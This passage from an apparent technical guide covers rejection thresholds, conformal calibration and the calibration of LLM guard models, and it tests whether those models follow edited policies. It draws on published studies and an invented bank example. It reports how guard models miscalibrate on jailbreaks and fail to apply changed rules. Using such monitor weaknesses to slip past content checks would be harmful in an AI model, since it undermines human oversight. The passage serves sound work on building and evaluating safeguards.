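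Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a threshold on the top probability can give arbitrarily bad decisions for this reason. In their example, all the known labels are equally likely. With the bank's ten purposes, softmax would give each one 0.1 whether the request had a 5% or a 95% chance of being out of scope, so no threshold could separate the two cases.

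### Adding the chance of being unknown

A better rule also takes into account that turning away an out-of-scope request is the right response and costs nothing. Let $p$ be the top softmax score and $q$ the chance that the request is in scope. If a false acceptance costs 10, like a wrong label, then:

- Accepting costs $10q(1-p)$ for a possible wrong label, plus $10(1-q)$ for a possible false acceptance.
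- Rejecting costs $q$, because it does harm only if the request was in scope.

Dividing both by $q$ shows that the bank should reject when

$$10(1-p) + 10\,\frac{1-q}{q} > 1$$

For the request above, the left side is 0.3 + 4.3 = 4.6, so the bank should reject it. The bank should accept a request with a top score of 0.97 only if the chance that it is out of scope is below about 6.5%.

The optimal rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derive adds a weighted chance of a wrong label to a weighted ratio of how common the request is among out-of-scope requests to how common it is among in-scope ones. Chow's rule is the special case in which the ratio's weight is zero. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) also derive a weighted sum in *SCOD*, so a builder who thresholds a single score instead of such a sum is generally using a worse rule than necessary.

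The ratio is hard to estimate. One method from Narasimhan and colleagues needs no out-of-scope examples and uses an existing rejection score in place of the ratio. Another uses a sample of unlabelled traffic, which a bank can easily collect. The builder trains a model to distinguish this traffic from known in-scope requests, then corrects for the in-scope requests in the traffic.

Suppose one kind of message is 1.5 times as common in the bank's traffic as in its in-scope examples. In-scope requests make up 96% of the traffic, so 0.96/1.5, or 64%, of these messages are in scope and 36% are not. When unknown requests are rare, an error of just 5% in the estimated ratio can change the decision. If the ratio is 1.00, the chance of being out of scope is 4%, and the bank would accept a request with a top score of 0.97. If the ratio is 1.05, the chance is 8.6%, and the bank would reject the same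 request.

A correct formula can do worse than the simple threshold it replaces if this estimate is poor, as Narasimhan and colleagues found in their experiments, all on images. They used the photo collection ImageNet as the in-scope data and eight other collections as unknowns, and measured the loss from errors over a range of rejection rates. The combined rule beat a threshold on the top probability on five of the eight collections when one rejection score replaced the ratio, but did worse on all eight with a different score.

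More in-scope data would not solve this. Franc and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably learn the best combination from in-scope examples alone. Their proof extends a result by Fang and colleagues on detection by itself.

### How the base rate changes the best threshold

The precision of a gate, as noted earlier, depends on how common out-of-scope requests are, and so does the best threshold. Suppose the bank's gate rejects 5% of in-scope requests and 90% of out-of-scope ones. On a normal day it marks 480 of the 9,600 in-scope requests and 360 of the 400 out-of-scope requests as unknown. That makes 840 rejections, of which 43% are correct, and 40 out-of-scope requests get through. The same gate gives quite different results when the share of out-of-scope requests changes:

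| Out-of-scope share | False rejections | Correct rejections | Share of rejections that are correct | Out-of-scope requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| 4% | 480 | 360 | 43% | 40 |
| 20% | 400 | 1,800 | 82% | 200 |

To see how the best threshold moves, suppose the bank can set the gate to reject 1%, 5% or 10% of in-scope requests, and that it would then catch 60%, 90% or 94% of the out-of-scope ones. If a false rejection costs 1 and a false acceptance costs 10, the daily costs are:

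| In-scope requests rejected | Cost at a 1% share | Cost at a 4% share | Cost at a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **499** | 1,696 | 8,080 |
| 5% | 595 | **880** | 2,400 |
| 10% | 1,050 | 1,200 | **2,000** |

These costs leave out in-scope requests assigned the wrong purpose. The 5% setting is best on a normal day, but it would be too strict if requests outside the ten purposes were rare and too lenient if they were common. If fewer than about 0.55% of requests were out of scope, the 5% setting would cost more than having no gate.

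The bank can estimate the share of out-of-scope requests only by labelling a random sample of traffic, and the estimate goes out of date. Franc and colleagues note that this share is usually unknown and often changes, so they leave it out of their formulation. The builder instead sets the minimum fraction of in-scope requests that the system must accept, and can meet that requirement with in-scope data alone.

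### Split conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. The split version keeps the requests used for setting the threshold separate from those used for training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it for sets of possible labels, but the same steps work for a gate. With 199 calibration requests and a budget of 5% for false rejections, the bank would proceed as follows:

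1. It trains the classifier and chooses the rejection score. After this it changes neither.
2. It collects 199 in-scope requests that played no part in training or in choosing the score.
3. It computes the rejection score of each request and sorts the scores from smallest to largest.
4. It multiplies 199 + 1 by 0.95 and rounds up if necessary. The result is 190.
5. It uses the 190th smallest score as the threshold and rejects any new request that scores higher.

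This works because of how the requests rank by score. If a new in-scope request and the 199 calibration requests all come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. The gate rejects it only if it ranks in the top ten, so its chance of being rejected is 10/200, or 5%. Tied scores can only lower that chance.

The guarantee holds for a poor classifier as well as for a good one, because this argument doesn't depend on what the score measures. But the calibration requests must be in scope. If the bank used 199 requests straight from its traffic, about eight would be out of scope. If those eight had the highest scores, only one in-scope request would lie above the threshold, and the gate would reject about 1% of in-scope requests instead of 5%. It would also miss more out-of-scope requests.

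Li and colleagues use this kind of calibration for their probe, but they state a weaker bound on the false rejection rate, the budget plus $1/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the number of calibration requests. With a 5% budget and 199 requests, the bound is 5.5%. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the standard method keeps the rate at or below the budget and, without ties, at most $1/(M+1)$ below it. The extra term would be appropriate if a builder took the ordinary 95% point of the calibration scores and left out the "+ 1" in the fourth step. With 100 requests, for instance, the ordinary 95% point is the 95th score, which gives a false rejection rate of 6/101, or 5.9%. The corrected rank is 96, which gives 5/101, or just under 5%. The difference matters only for small calibration sets.

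### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn, but the bank draws only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the guarantee fixes only the mean of the rate's distribution across calibration sets, and that the tail shows how often a builder gets a bad one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that, for a budget $\alpha$ and $n$ calibration requests, the long-run false rejection rate exactly follows a Beta distribution with mean $\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. This holds when no scores are tied and $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number. With a 5% budget and 199 requests, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/201}$, or about 1.5 percentage points. The table shows how the spread shrinks with more data.

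| Calibration requests | Score used as threshold | Standard deviation of the false rejection rate | The same, in requests a day | Bound stated by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th, the largest | 4.8 points | about 460 | 10% |
| 199 | 190th | 1.5 points | about 150 | 5.5% |
| 1,999 | 1,900th | 0.5 points | about 50 | 5.05% |

If the bank calibrates on 199 requests, there is roughly a one in ten chance that its false rejection rate will be above 7%, which would mean wrongly rejecting more than 670 customers a day. There is about a 46% chance that the rate will be above 5%. A bank that has promised its regulator a maximum of 5% needs a stronger guarantee.

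Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to get it by choosing a more cautious threshold from the same distribution. If the bank uses the 194th smallest score instead of the 190th, the chance that its true rate of false rejections exceeds 5% falls to about 6%. The average rate also falls, to 3%, so the gate will catch fewer out-of-scope requests.

These figures assume that the calibration requests are independent. If half of the 199 requests came from a single afternoon when the card system was down, the set would contain less information and the spread would be wider.

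At a 5% budget, Li and colleagues report false rejection rates between 1.1% and 8.6% on five datasets. This variation is consistent with the theory. With 100 calibration requests and 200 test requests, for example, a measured rate would typically differ from 5% by two or three points.

The guarantee also requires new in-scope requests to resemble the calibration requests. It can fail when customers change how they word their requests, as happened to the Mahalanobis score on paraphrases. The bank would therefore have to recalibrate after adding voice input, for example, or after any update to the classifier. A change in the share of out-of-scope traffic does not affect the guarantee, because the false rejection rate covers only in-scope requests.

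Most importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover the share of unknown requests that the gate catches. A gate that scored requests at random would meet the 5% budget but catch only 5% of unknown requests. With this kind of threshold, a linear probe caught 94% of the unknown requests from BANKING77 in one experiment by Li and colleagues, compared with the 4% mentioned earlier. The false rejection guarantee is the same in both cases, so the bank still needs the near, far and held-out groups of its test set to tell which kind of gate it has.

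### Separate thresholds for each category

A rate of 5% over all in-scope requests can hide large differences between purposes. The bank's 480 false rejections might be distributed like this:

| Purpose | Requests a day | False rejections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check balance | 4,800 | 96 | 2% |
| Dispute a charge | 480 | 192 | 40% |
| The other eight | 4,320 | 192 | 4.4% |

Customers describe disputed charges in many different ways, so these requests may well have higher scores, and a single threshold would then reject two in five of them. Calibrating each purpose separately fixes this. The bank scores how badly a request fits each purpose, for example as one minus that purpose's probability, and sets each threshold from that purpose's calibration requests. It marks a request as unknown only if its scores exceed all ten thresholds. A genuine dispute has at most a 5% chance of exceeding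 its own threshold, on average over calibration sets, so it has at most a 5% chance of being rejected.

This takes much more data. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the minimum as $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples per category, which is 19 for a 5% budget. With fewer, the method has no valid threshold, so it must treat the category as a possible match for every request. If even one of the bank's purposes had only 18 calibration requests, the gate could not reject anything.

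Even 19 requests are too few in practice, because the false rejection rate for that purpose would have a standard deviation of nearly five percentage points. The bank needs 1,990 requests to have 199 for each of the ten purposes, and requests for the rare purposes take the most work to find. Disputed charges make up 4.8% of its traffic, so staff would have to read about 4,100 random requests to find 199 of them. The bank could instead pool several rare purposes under one threshold, but the 5% rate would then hold only for the pool as a whole.

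Separate thresholds can also let in more unknown requests. Disputes are varied, so the bank has to set a lenient threshold to accept 95% of them, and out-of-scope requests that resemble disputes will also pass. If such requests are common, the bank may choose a higher false rejection rate for disputes.

Another reason to set separate thresholds is that some mistakes cost more than others. If a rejection costs 1, a wrongly started transfer costs 50, and a wrongly started branch search costs 2, Chow's rule allows an error chance of up to 2% for the transfer and 50% for the search. Thresholds based on costs protect customers from harmful mistakes, while separate conformal thresholds spread false rejections more evenly, and the bank can't expect one set of thresholds to do both.

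The best threshold for a guard model depends on the category of harm, because a miss is worse in some categories than in others. Wang and Li's guard model lets the operator choose the active categories and the threshold for each request, and Wang and Li suggest thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the probability of "unsafe". If a miss is $m$ times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is $1/(1+m)$, so 0.3 suits an operator who considers a miss about 2.3 times as bad. For self-harm, where a miss might be 100 times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.01. For unauthorised advice, where a miss might be twice as bad, it should be about 0.33.

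The model gives one probability for all the active categories together, so the bank would have to run it once for each category that needs its own threshold.

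## Checking calibration

The cost rules for setting a threshold treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The bank can check this by labelling a sample of requests, but the usual summary of the results can look good even when the classifier is badly overconfident about unknown requests and rare categories.

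### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose staff label 960 in-scope requests and sort them into bins by the classifier's top probability:

| Confidence | Requests | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 60 | 0.65 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 164 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
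| 0.9–1.0 | 560 | 0.97 | 532 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it, as all five do here.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of requests in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

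Here $n_m$ is the number of requests in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. For the bank this gives (2 + 3 + 5 + 8 + 11.2)/960, or 3.0%.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the scores are useful. If a classifier got 85.6% of these requests right and gave every request a confidence of 0.86, its ECE would be close to zero, but the bank couldn't use that score to decide which requests to reject.

Small samples push ECE up because random gaps in either direction count as errors. In a bin of 25 requests with a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about five points, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would appear miscalibrated.

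### Two ways a low ECE misleads

All 960 requests in the table have a correct label, but 4% of the bank's real traffic is out of scope and has none. Adding 40 out-of-scope requests would match that share, and the classifier would label all of them incorrectly. If 30 of them land in the top bin and 10 in the next one, with the same average confidence as the requests already there, accuracy in the top bin falls from 95% to 90% and ECE rises from 3.0% to 6.7%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. With 240 out-of-scope requests (20% of the total), split between the bins in the same proportions, ECE would be about 21%.

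ECE can also miss poor calibration on a rare category. Suppose a bin holds 1,000 requests, 50 of them disputed charges, and the average confidence is 0.90. If the classifier is right on 30 of the disputes and 870 of the other requests, the bin's accuracy is 90% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. But the classifier is right on only 60% of the disputes, so its confidence in them is 30 points too high.

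The bank should compare average confidence with accuracy separately for each purpose and each category of harm. With only about 100 labelled requests in a category, one comparison over the whole category is more reliable than an expected calibration error (ECE) with many bins. The bank should also do this for each version of its policy, using labels that follow that version. After a rule changes, the old labels can make a guard model look calibrated when it is still confidently applying the old rule.

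### Calibration of the unknown output

If a calibrated gate gives each request in a group a 70% chance of being unknown, about 70% of them will be unknown. The linear probe of Li and colleagues outputs a number between 0 and 1, but this is not necessarily the chance that a request is unknown, because its meaning depends on the mix of examples used in training.

If the bank trains a probe on equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope requests, and the probe is perfectly calibrated on this mix, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a request is out of scope. But the bank's traffic has 24 in-scope requests for every out-of-scope one, so the odds become 7 to 72, a chance of 7/79, or about 9%. A request would need a score of about 0.98 to have a 70% chance of being out of scope. A conformal threshold is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores, but a threshold based on costs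 would reject far too many in-scope requests.

To check the corrected probabilities, staff can label 100 requests that the gate scored between 0.65 and 0.75. If 70 are unknown, the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 79%. Picking requests by score takes less reading than using a random sample.

Low scores need the same check, but on a larger sample of requests. If the gate gives 9,000 requests a day an average 1% chance of being unknown, it predicts 90 unknown requests a day. If the true share is 3%, there are 270. That means three times as many false acceptances as expected, even though a gap of two percentage points looks harmless on a reliability diagram.

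### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows what the bank gains by rejecting the classifier's least confident decisions. Coverage is the share of requests that the classifier accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. The table gives five points on two curves, one for the 960 in-scope requests and one for the same requests plus the 40 out-of-scope ones.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage, in-scope only | Risk, in-scope only | Coverage, all requests | Risk, all requests |
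|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58% | 5.0% | 59% | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 8.4% | 80% | 13.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 10.9% | 90% | 14.9% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 12.8% | 96% | 16.5% |
| None | 100% | 14.4% | 100% | 17.8% |

A bank that tested only in-scope requests would expect a 5.0% error rate at the strictest threshold but get almost twice that. Raising the threshold within this range can't remove the 30 out-of-scope requests in the top bin, so the bank needs a separate rejection score for them.

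The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. To calculate it, a builder sorts the requests by confidence score, highest first, computes the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and averages these rates. A score that orders requests at random has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate.

The curve can also help a company that sees only a guard model's verdicts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a verdict was correct, using only the text and the verdict. They tested these models on 13 datasets, leaving one out of training each time, and on three guard models: Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The best ranking for each guard model reduced AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. But to keep the error rate at or below 10%, a company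 could accept only 24% to 36% of the verdicts and would have to send the rest to another check.

### The 2024 study of guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of calibration in guard models. They tested nine open models on 12 public datasets. The models were three versions of Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis model, WildGuard, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project. They computed ECE with 15 bins from the probabilities each model gave to its two possible verdicts.

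WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. On one set of prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, far above their accuracy. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on a set of simple harmful prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation test.

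Guard models were much less well calibrated on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The six models that judge prompts had expected calibration errors between 34.9% and 69.3%. WildGuard had the lowest error and an F1 of 92.8%, so a guard model can classify attacks well and still give unreliable probabilities.

Calibration also varied widely depending on which model wrote the jailbreak responses. One HarmBench classifier had an ECE of 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on responses from Solar. Each of the ten models wrote only 33 to 69 of the responses, so chance explains part of the variation, though probably not a gap that wide.

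One cause of the errors is that guard models react to the prompt when they should judge only the answer. Liu and colleagues replaced the assistant's answers with a blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank answer an average 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one.

### What temperature scaling and contextual calibration achieved

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. If "unsafe" has a logit of 3 and "safe" has a logit of 0, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.95. With $T = 2$, the logit becomes 1.5 and the probability 0.82. The builder chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples. The top label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With two labels, the order of the confidence scores also stays the same, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change.

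Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The builder gives the guard model a blank input, records the probability of each verdict, and divides later probabilities by these values to correct for the model's bias toward one verdict. The table gives the average ECE for some of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. They fitted the temperature $T$ on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, and used that value for every other dataset.

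| Guard model and task | No correction | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| HarmBench (Mistral), responses | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

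The improvements are small, and contextual calibration made the results much worse in three of the six rows. The WildGuard result arises because contextual calibration divides the model's probabilities by those it gives a blank prompt, which are 99.5% for safe and 0.5% for unsafe. For a prompt with a 2% chance of being unsafe, dividing 0.98 by 0.995 gives about 0.98, and dividing 0.02 by 0.005 gives 4. Rescaling these to sum to 1 raises the chance of being unsafe to about 80%.

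This correction shifts many predictions towards "unsafe". WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on two datasets that contain only unsafe prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation test, where 69% of the prompts are safe. A near-zero ECE is therefore very weak evidence of good calibration when all the test items have the same correct answer.

### Newer guard models

Guard models released since the 2024 study are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared two models from that study, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with 11 others on seven datasets. The table shows six of the 13 models, each of which had its lowest ECE on the XSTest responses.

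| Guard model | Average ECE | XSTest responses | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% (OpenAI's moderation test) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% (BeaverTails) |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% (harmless prompts) |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% (BeaverTails) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% (OpenAI's moderation test) |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% (harmless prompts) |

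LLaDA-Guard, the team's own model, hides some of the words in a text and compares how well it can restore them assuming the text is "safe" and assuming it is "unsafe". This makes it slower than a guard model that predicts its verdict as a single token. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 is less than one point, and a builder should want a team that didn't develop the model to confirm it.

Llama Guard 4 has a somewhat higher ECE than its predecessor, but its average log loss is more than three times as high (1.69 compared with 0.47). Log loss penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong verdict. It is 4.6 when the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 1%, and 9.2 when that probability is 0.01%, while ECE is almost the same in both cases. The bank should therefore also count the errors that a classifier makes with more than 90% confidence, as Lek and colleagues do.

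The figures in this table are not comparable with those from 2024. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 19.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues found 7.7% and 8.0%. Differences in prompt templates or binning might explain the gap. A bank choosing between guard models should evaluate them all with the same code.

### Reading confidence from a model that reasons first

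A reasoning guard model writes an explanation before its verdict, so the first token of its output doesn't contain the verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, read its confidence as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning in full.
2. The program adds the opening of the verdict field, so that the next token has to be the label.
3. The program takes the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that position and turns them into two probabilities that add up to one.

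The result mostly measures how clearly the verdict follows from the reasoning. If the text has just concluded that a request is dangerous, "Unsafe" will almost certainly come next, whether or not the conclusion is right. To show this, the team stopped the reasoning after every token and read the probability of "Unsafe" each time. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end.

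Reasoning improved overall accuracy but made strict thresholds much less useful. With a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe items, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Many of the model's mistakes with reasoning had scores as extreme as its correct verdicts, so no threshold could separate the two.

Asking the model to state its confidence in words did even worse. On several datasets, it caught no unsafe items at the 1% setting. The "confidence" field that a guard model fills in along with its verdict is the same kind of stated confidence, so the bank shouldn't treat it as a probability.

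Running the reasoning several times and counting the verdicts may not help much either. Na (2026) did this with a guard model for text and images in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*. Two runs on the same text gave different verdicts only 2.5% of the time, so the vote would nearly always be unanimous. In the same model, 99.8% of the scores read from the verdict token were practically 0 or 1.

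Chegini and colleagues got better results by combining scores from one run with reasoning and one without, which kept most of the advantages of both. Na trained a small guard model that gives a score without reasoning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. When the model abstained on the half of the cases with the least confident scores, its error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. The benchmark came from the same project as the training data, so these figures may be better than a bank would see on its own traffic.

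### Why calibration doesn't carry over

A temperature corrects the average overconfidence in the examples used to fit it. Suppose a guard model is right on 95% of the requests to which it gives 99% confidence. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers that confidence to the correct 95%. On a new kind of traffic, the model might be right on only 80% of such requests. Correcting its confidence would then take a temperature of about 3.3, but with the old temperature it stays at 95%.

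A policy change can do more damage to calibration. When the bank forbids comparisons with competitors' prices, a guard model that doesn't apply the new rule will continue to allow them with high confidence. Those verdicts are now all wrong, though they were right the day before. A higher temperature wouldn't separate them from the thousands of verdicts that are still right, because it would lower the model's confidence in all of them.

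In the 2024 study, fitting the temperature on 100 examples similar to the test data worked better than fitting it on 450 examples from XSTest. On one set of prompts, the XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while the temperature from similar examples lowered it to 16.4%. On responses, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the temperature from similar examples lowered it to 8.6%.

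The problem predates guard models. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a question-answering system on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar sources. When the system used its own probabilities to choose which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them while keeping its accuracy at 80%. Choosing with a separate model, trained to predict the system's errors partly on data from another unfamiliar source, raised this to 56%.

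Faulkner and colleagues found a similar pattern in guard models. On datasets left out of training, all 15 of their combinations of a guard model and an error predictor had an ECE of at least 20.6%. Yet the best combination, for gpt-oss-safeguard, still had an AUROC of 0.78 for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The change of data affected the order of the scores much less than it affected their values. A bank that moves to a new kind of traffic can therefore often keep its score, but it should choose the threshold again using newly labelled requests.

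Better training may reduce the problem. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a confidence threshold chosen on development data remained useful with unfamiliar policies when training included a penalty for poor calibration. Without the penalty, the model accepted far fewer cases at its threshold. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that training guard models to score paraphrases alike also improved calibration.

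### How many labelled requests are enough

Suppose the bank accepts a 5% error rate and wants to know if the true rate has reached 8%. In a sample of 400 requests, it would expect 20 errors at 5% and 32 at 8%. If it raises an alarm at 28 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when the true rate is 5%, and detect a true rate of 8% about 80% of the time.

With only 100 requests, error rates of 5% and 8% would produce 5 and 8 errors on average, and chance can easily reverse that order. To keep false alarms below 5%, the bank would have to set the alarm at ten errors, and it would then miss an 8% rate more than 70% of the time.

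Comparing two versions of a classifier takes more data, because both error rates are uncertain. If each version is tested on a separate sample, the bank needs about 1,060 requests per version to tell a 5% error rate from an 8% one with the same reliability. Running both versions on the same requests usually reduces this number, because the bank can focus on the requests where their results differ.

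These numbers apply to each category that the bank wants to judge separately. Checking all ten purposes takes 4,000 labelled requests. Staff would have to read about 8,300 random requests to find 400 disputed charges. For rare purposes, the bank may be able to detect only large changes. A sample of 100 is enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 20%.

### A checklist

The bank should use a random sample of real traffic for these checks, except where noted in the table. It should repeat them after every change to the model or policy, since fine-tuning can also weaken a classifier's ability to reject.

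| What to compute | What a bad result looks like |
|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | The bins with the highest confidence lie well below the diagonal |
| Histogram of confidence scores | Nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, including those of wrong verdicts |
| ECE with and without out-of-scope requests | It is low without them and much higher with them |
| Average confidence and accuracy for each purpose and harm category | One category has a gap of 10 points or more while the overall ECE is low |
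| The same comparison for each policy version, with labels that follow that version | The gap is small under the old policy and large under the new one |
| Share of unknown requests among 100 that the gate scored near 70% | Far fewer than 70 prove to be unknown |
| Share of unknown requests among those with the lowest scores | It is several times what the scores predict |
| Risk-coverage curve, counting accepted out-of-scope requests as errors | The curve is nearly flat, so rejecting more requests hardly lowers the error rate |
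| Share of all decisions that are wrong with over 90% confidence | It stays the same or grows after an update that improved accuracy |
| Confidence interval for every error rate | It includes both a rate the bank could accept and one it could not |

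## Testing whether a guard model follows changed rules

When someone edits the policy text given to a guard model, the model may change its verdicts immediately, or it may keep applying the rules it learned in training. An ordinary test set rarely shows which it does, because the training rules and the rules in the prompt mostly agree. If both forbid help with fraud, a correct verdict on a fraud request doesn't show which rules the model applied.

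To test whether a guard model follows changed rules, a builder can give it a policy unlike those in its training, remove only the rule that a text violates, reorder the rules, or have it judge the same text under two policies that require opposite verdicts.

### An unseen policy

Liu and colleagues, from Bloomberg and two universities, compared each of five guard models with the general-purpose language model it was developed from. They tested the models on a familiar policy and an unseen one, and included the relevant policy in each prompt. The familiar policy was a list of harm categories that many guard models use in training, published by the industry group MLCommons, and its test set was Aegis 2.0. The unseen policy came with FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 test items in eight categories, including financial misconduct, disclosure of confidential information and lapses of impartiality.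 The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard model | Aegis 2.0: guard | Aegis 2.0: general model | FinancialRisk: guard | FinancialRisk: general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B, from Google | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

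These figures come from the paper's table; its text puts Llama Guard 3 8B slightly lower on both tests.

The general models act as a control. If the financial requests were simply harder, both kinds of model should lose about as many points, but Llama Guard 3 8B lost 12 and its general counterpart lost 2. On FinancialRisk, these two models differed almost entirely in recall. Their precision was nearly the same (0.80 and 0.79), but the guard model missed 45% of violations and the general model missed 17%.

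The pattern has exceptions. Granite Guardian lost only two points, and the smallest Llama Guard beat its general counterpart, which flagged so much that only 38% of its flags were right. In four of the five pairs, the guard model also had a higher F1 than the general model at naming the violated category. When Llama Guard 3 8B named a financial category, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 41% for the general model. So Llama Guard 3 8B can often match a request to an unfamiliar rule, but it too rarely classifies the request as a violation.

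These pairs don't prove that safety training caused the loss, because a company may change several things when it turns a general model into a guard. Liu and colleagues therefore trained two small general models on Aegis 2.0 themselves, in the ordinary way, and both reached an F1 of 0.87 on its test set. On FinancialRisk, Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.81 to 0.75, while Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.54 to 0.71. But both lost almost all their ability to name the violated financial category, with F1 falling from 0.19 to 0.02 for Llama and to 0.01 for Gemma.

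One possible cause is that the trained models kept using the old codes. S3 means criminal planning in the Aegis list but defamation in the financial list. A model that learned to output S3 for anything like fraud would output the wrong code under the new list even if it identified the type of request correctly. This is a guess, but a builder could check it by counting which codes the model outputs.

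The models missed most often on the rules least like the MLCommons ones. Across seven models, including a general model and two that the team trained, the average miss rate was 57% for financial impartiality and 54% for confidential disclosure, but only 11% for posts that might cause embarrassing headlines. The invented bank's new rule against revealing its security checks is closest to confidential disclosure, so the bank shouldn't assume that adding the rule to the prompt is enough.

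High accuracy on an unseen policy also does not prove that a model is following that policy. A general model may flag a request about insider trading without using the policy, because its training data described insider trading as illegal. The builder has to change a rule to find out whether the verdict depends on it.

### Removing only the violated rule

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rules, which changes the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". They tested three models: Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba with four billion parameters; the same model with step-by-step reasoning; and DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply policies written by users.

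| Model | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

DynaGuard, the model built for changing policies, did worst. In 64% of cases, it did not change its verdict to "safe" after the rule behind the verdict was removed. If a guard model behaved like this after the bank dropped its ban on talk about cryptocurrency, it would keep blocking about two-thirds of the requests the ban used to cover.

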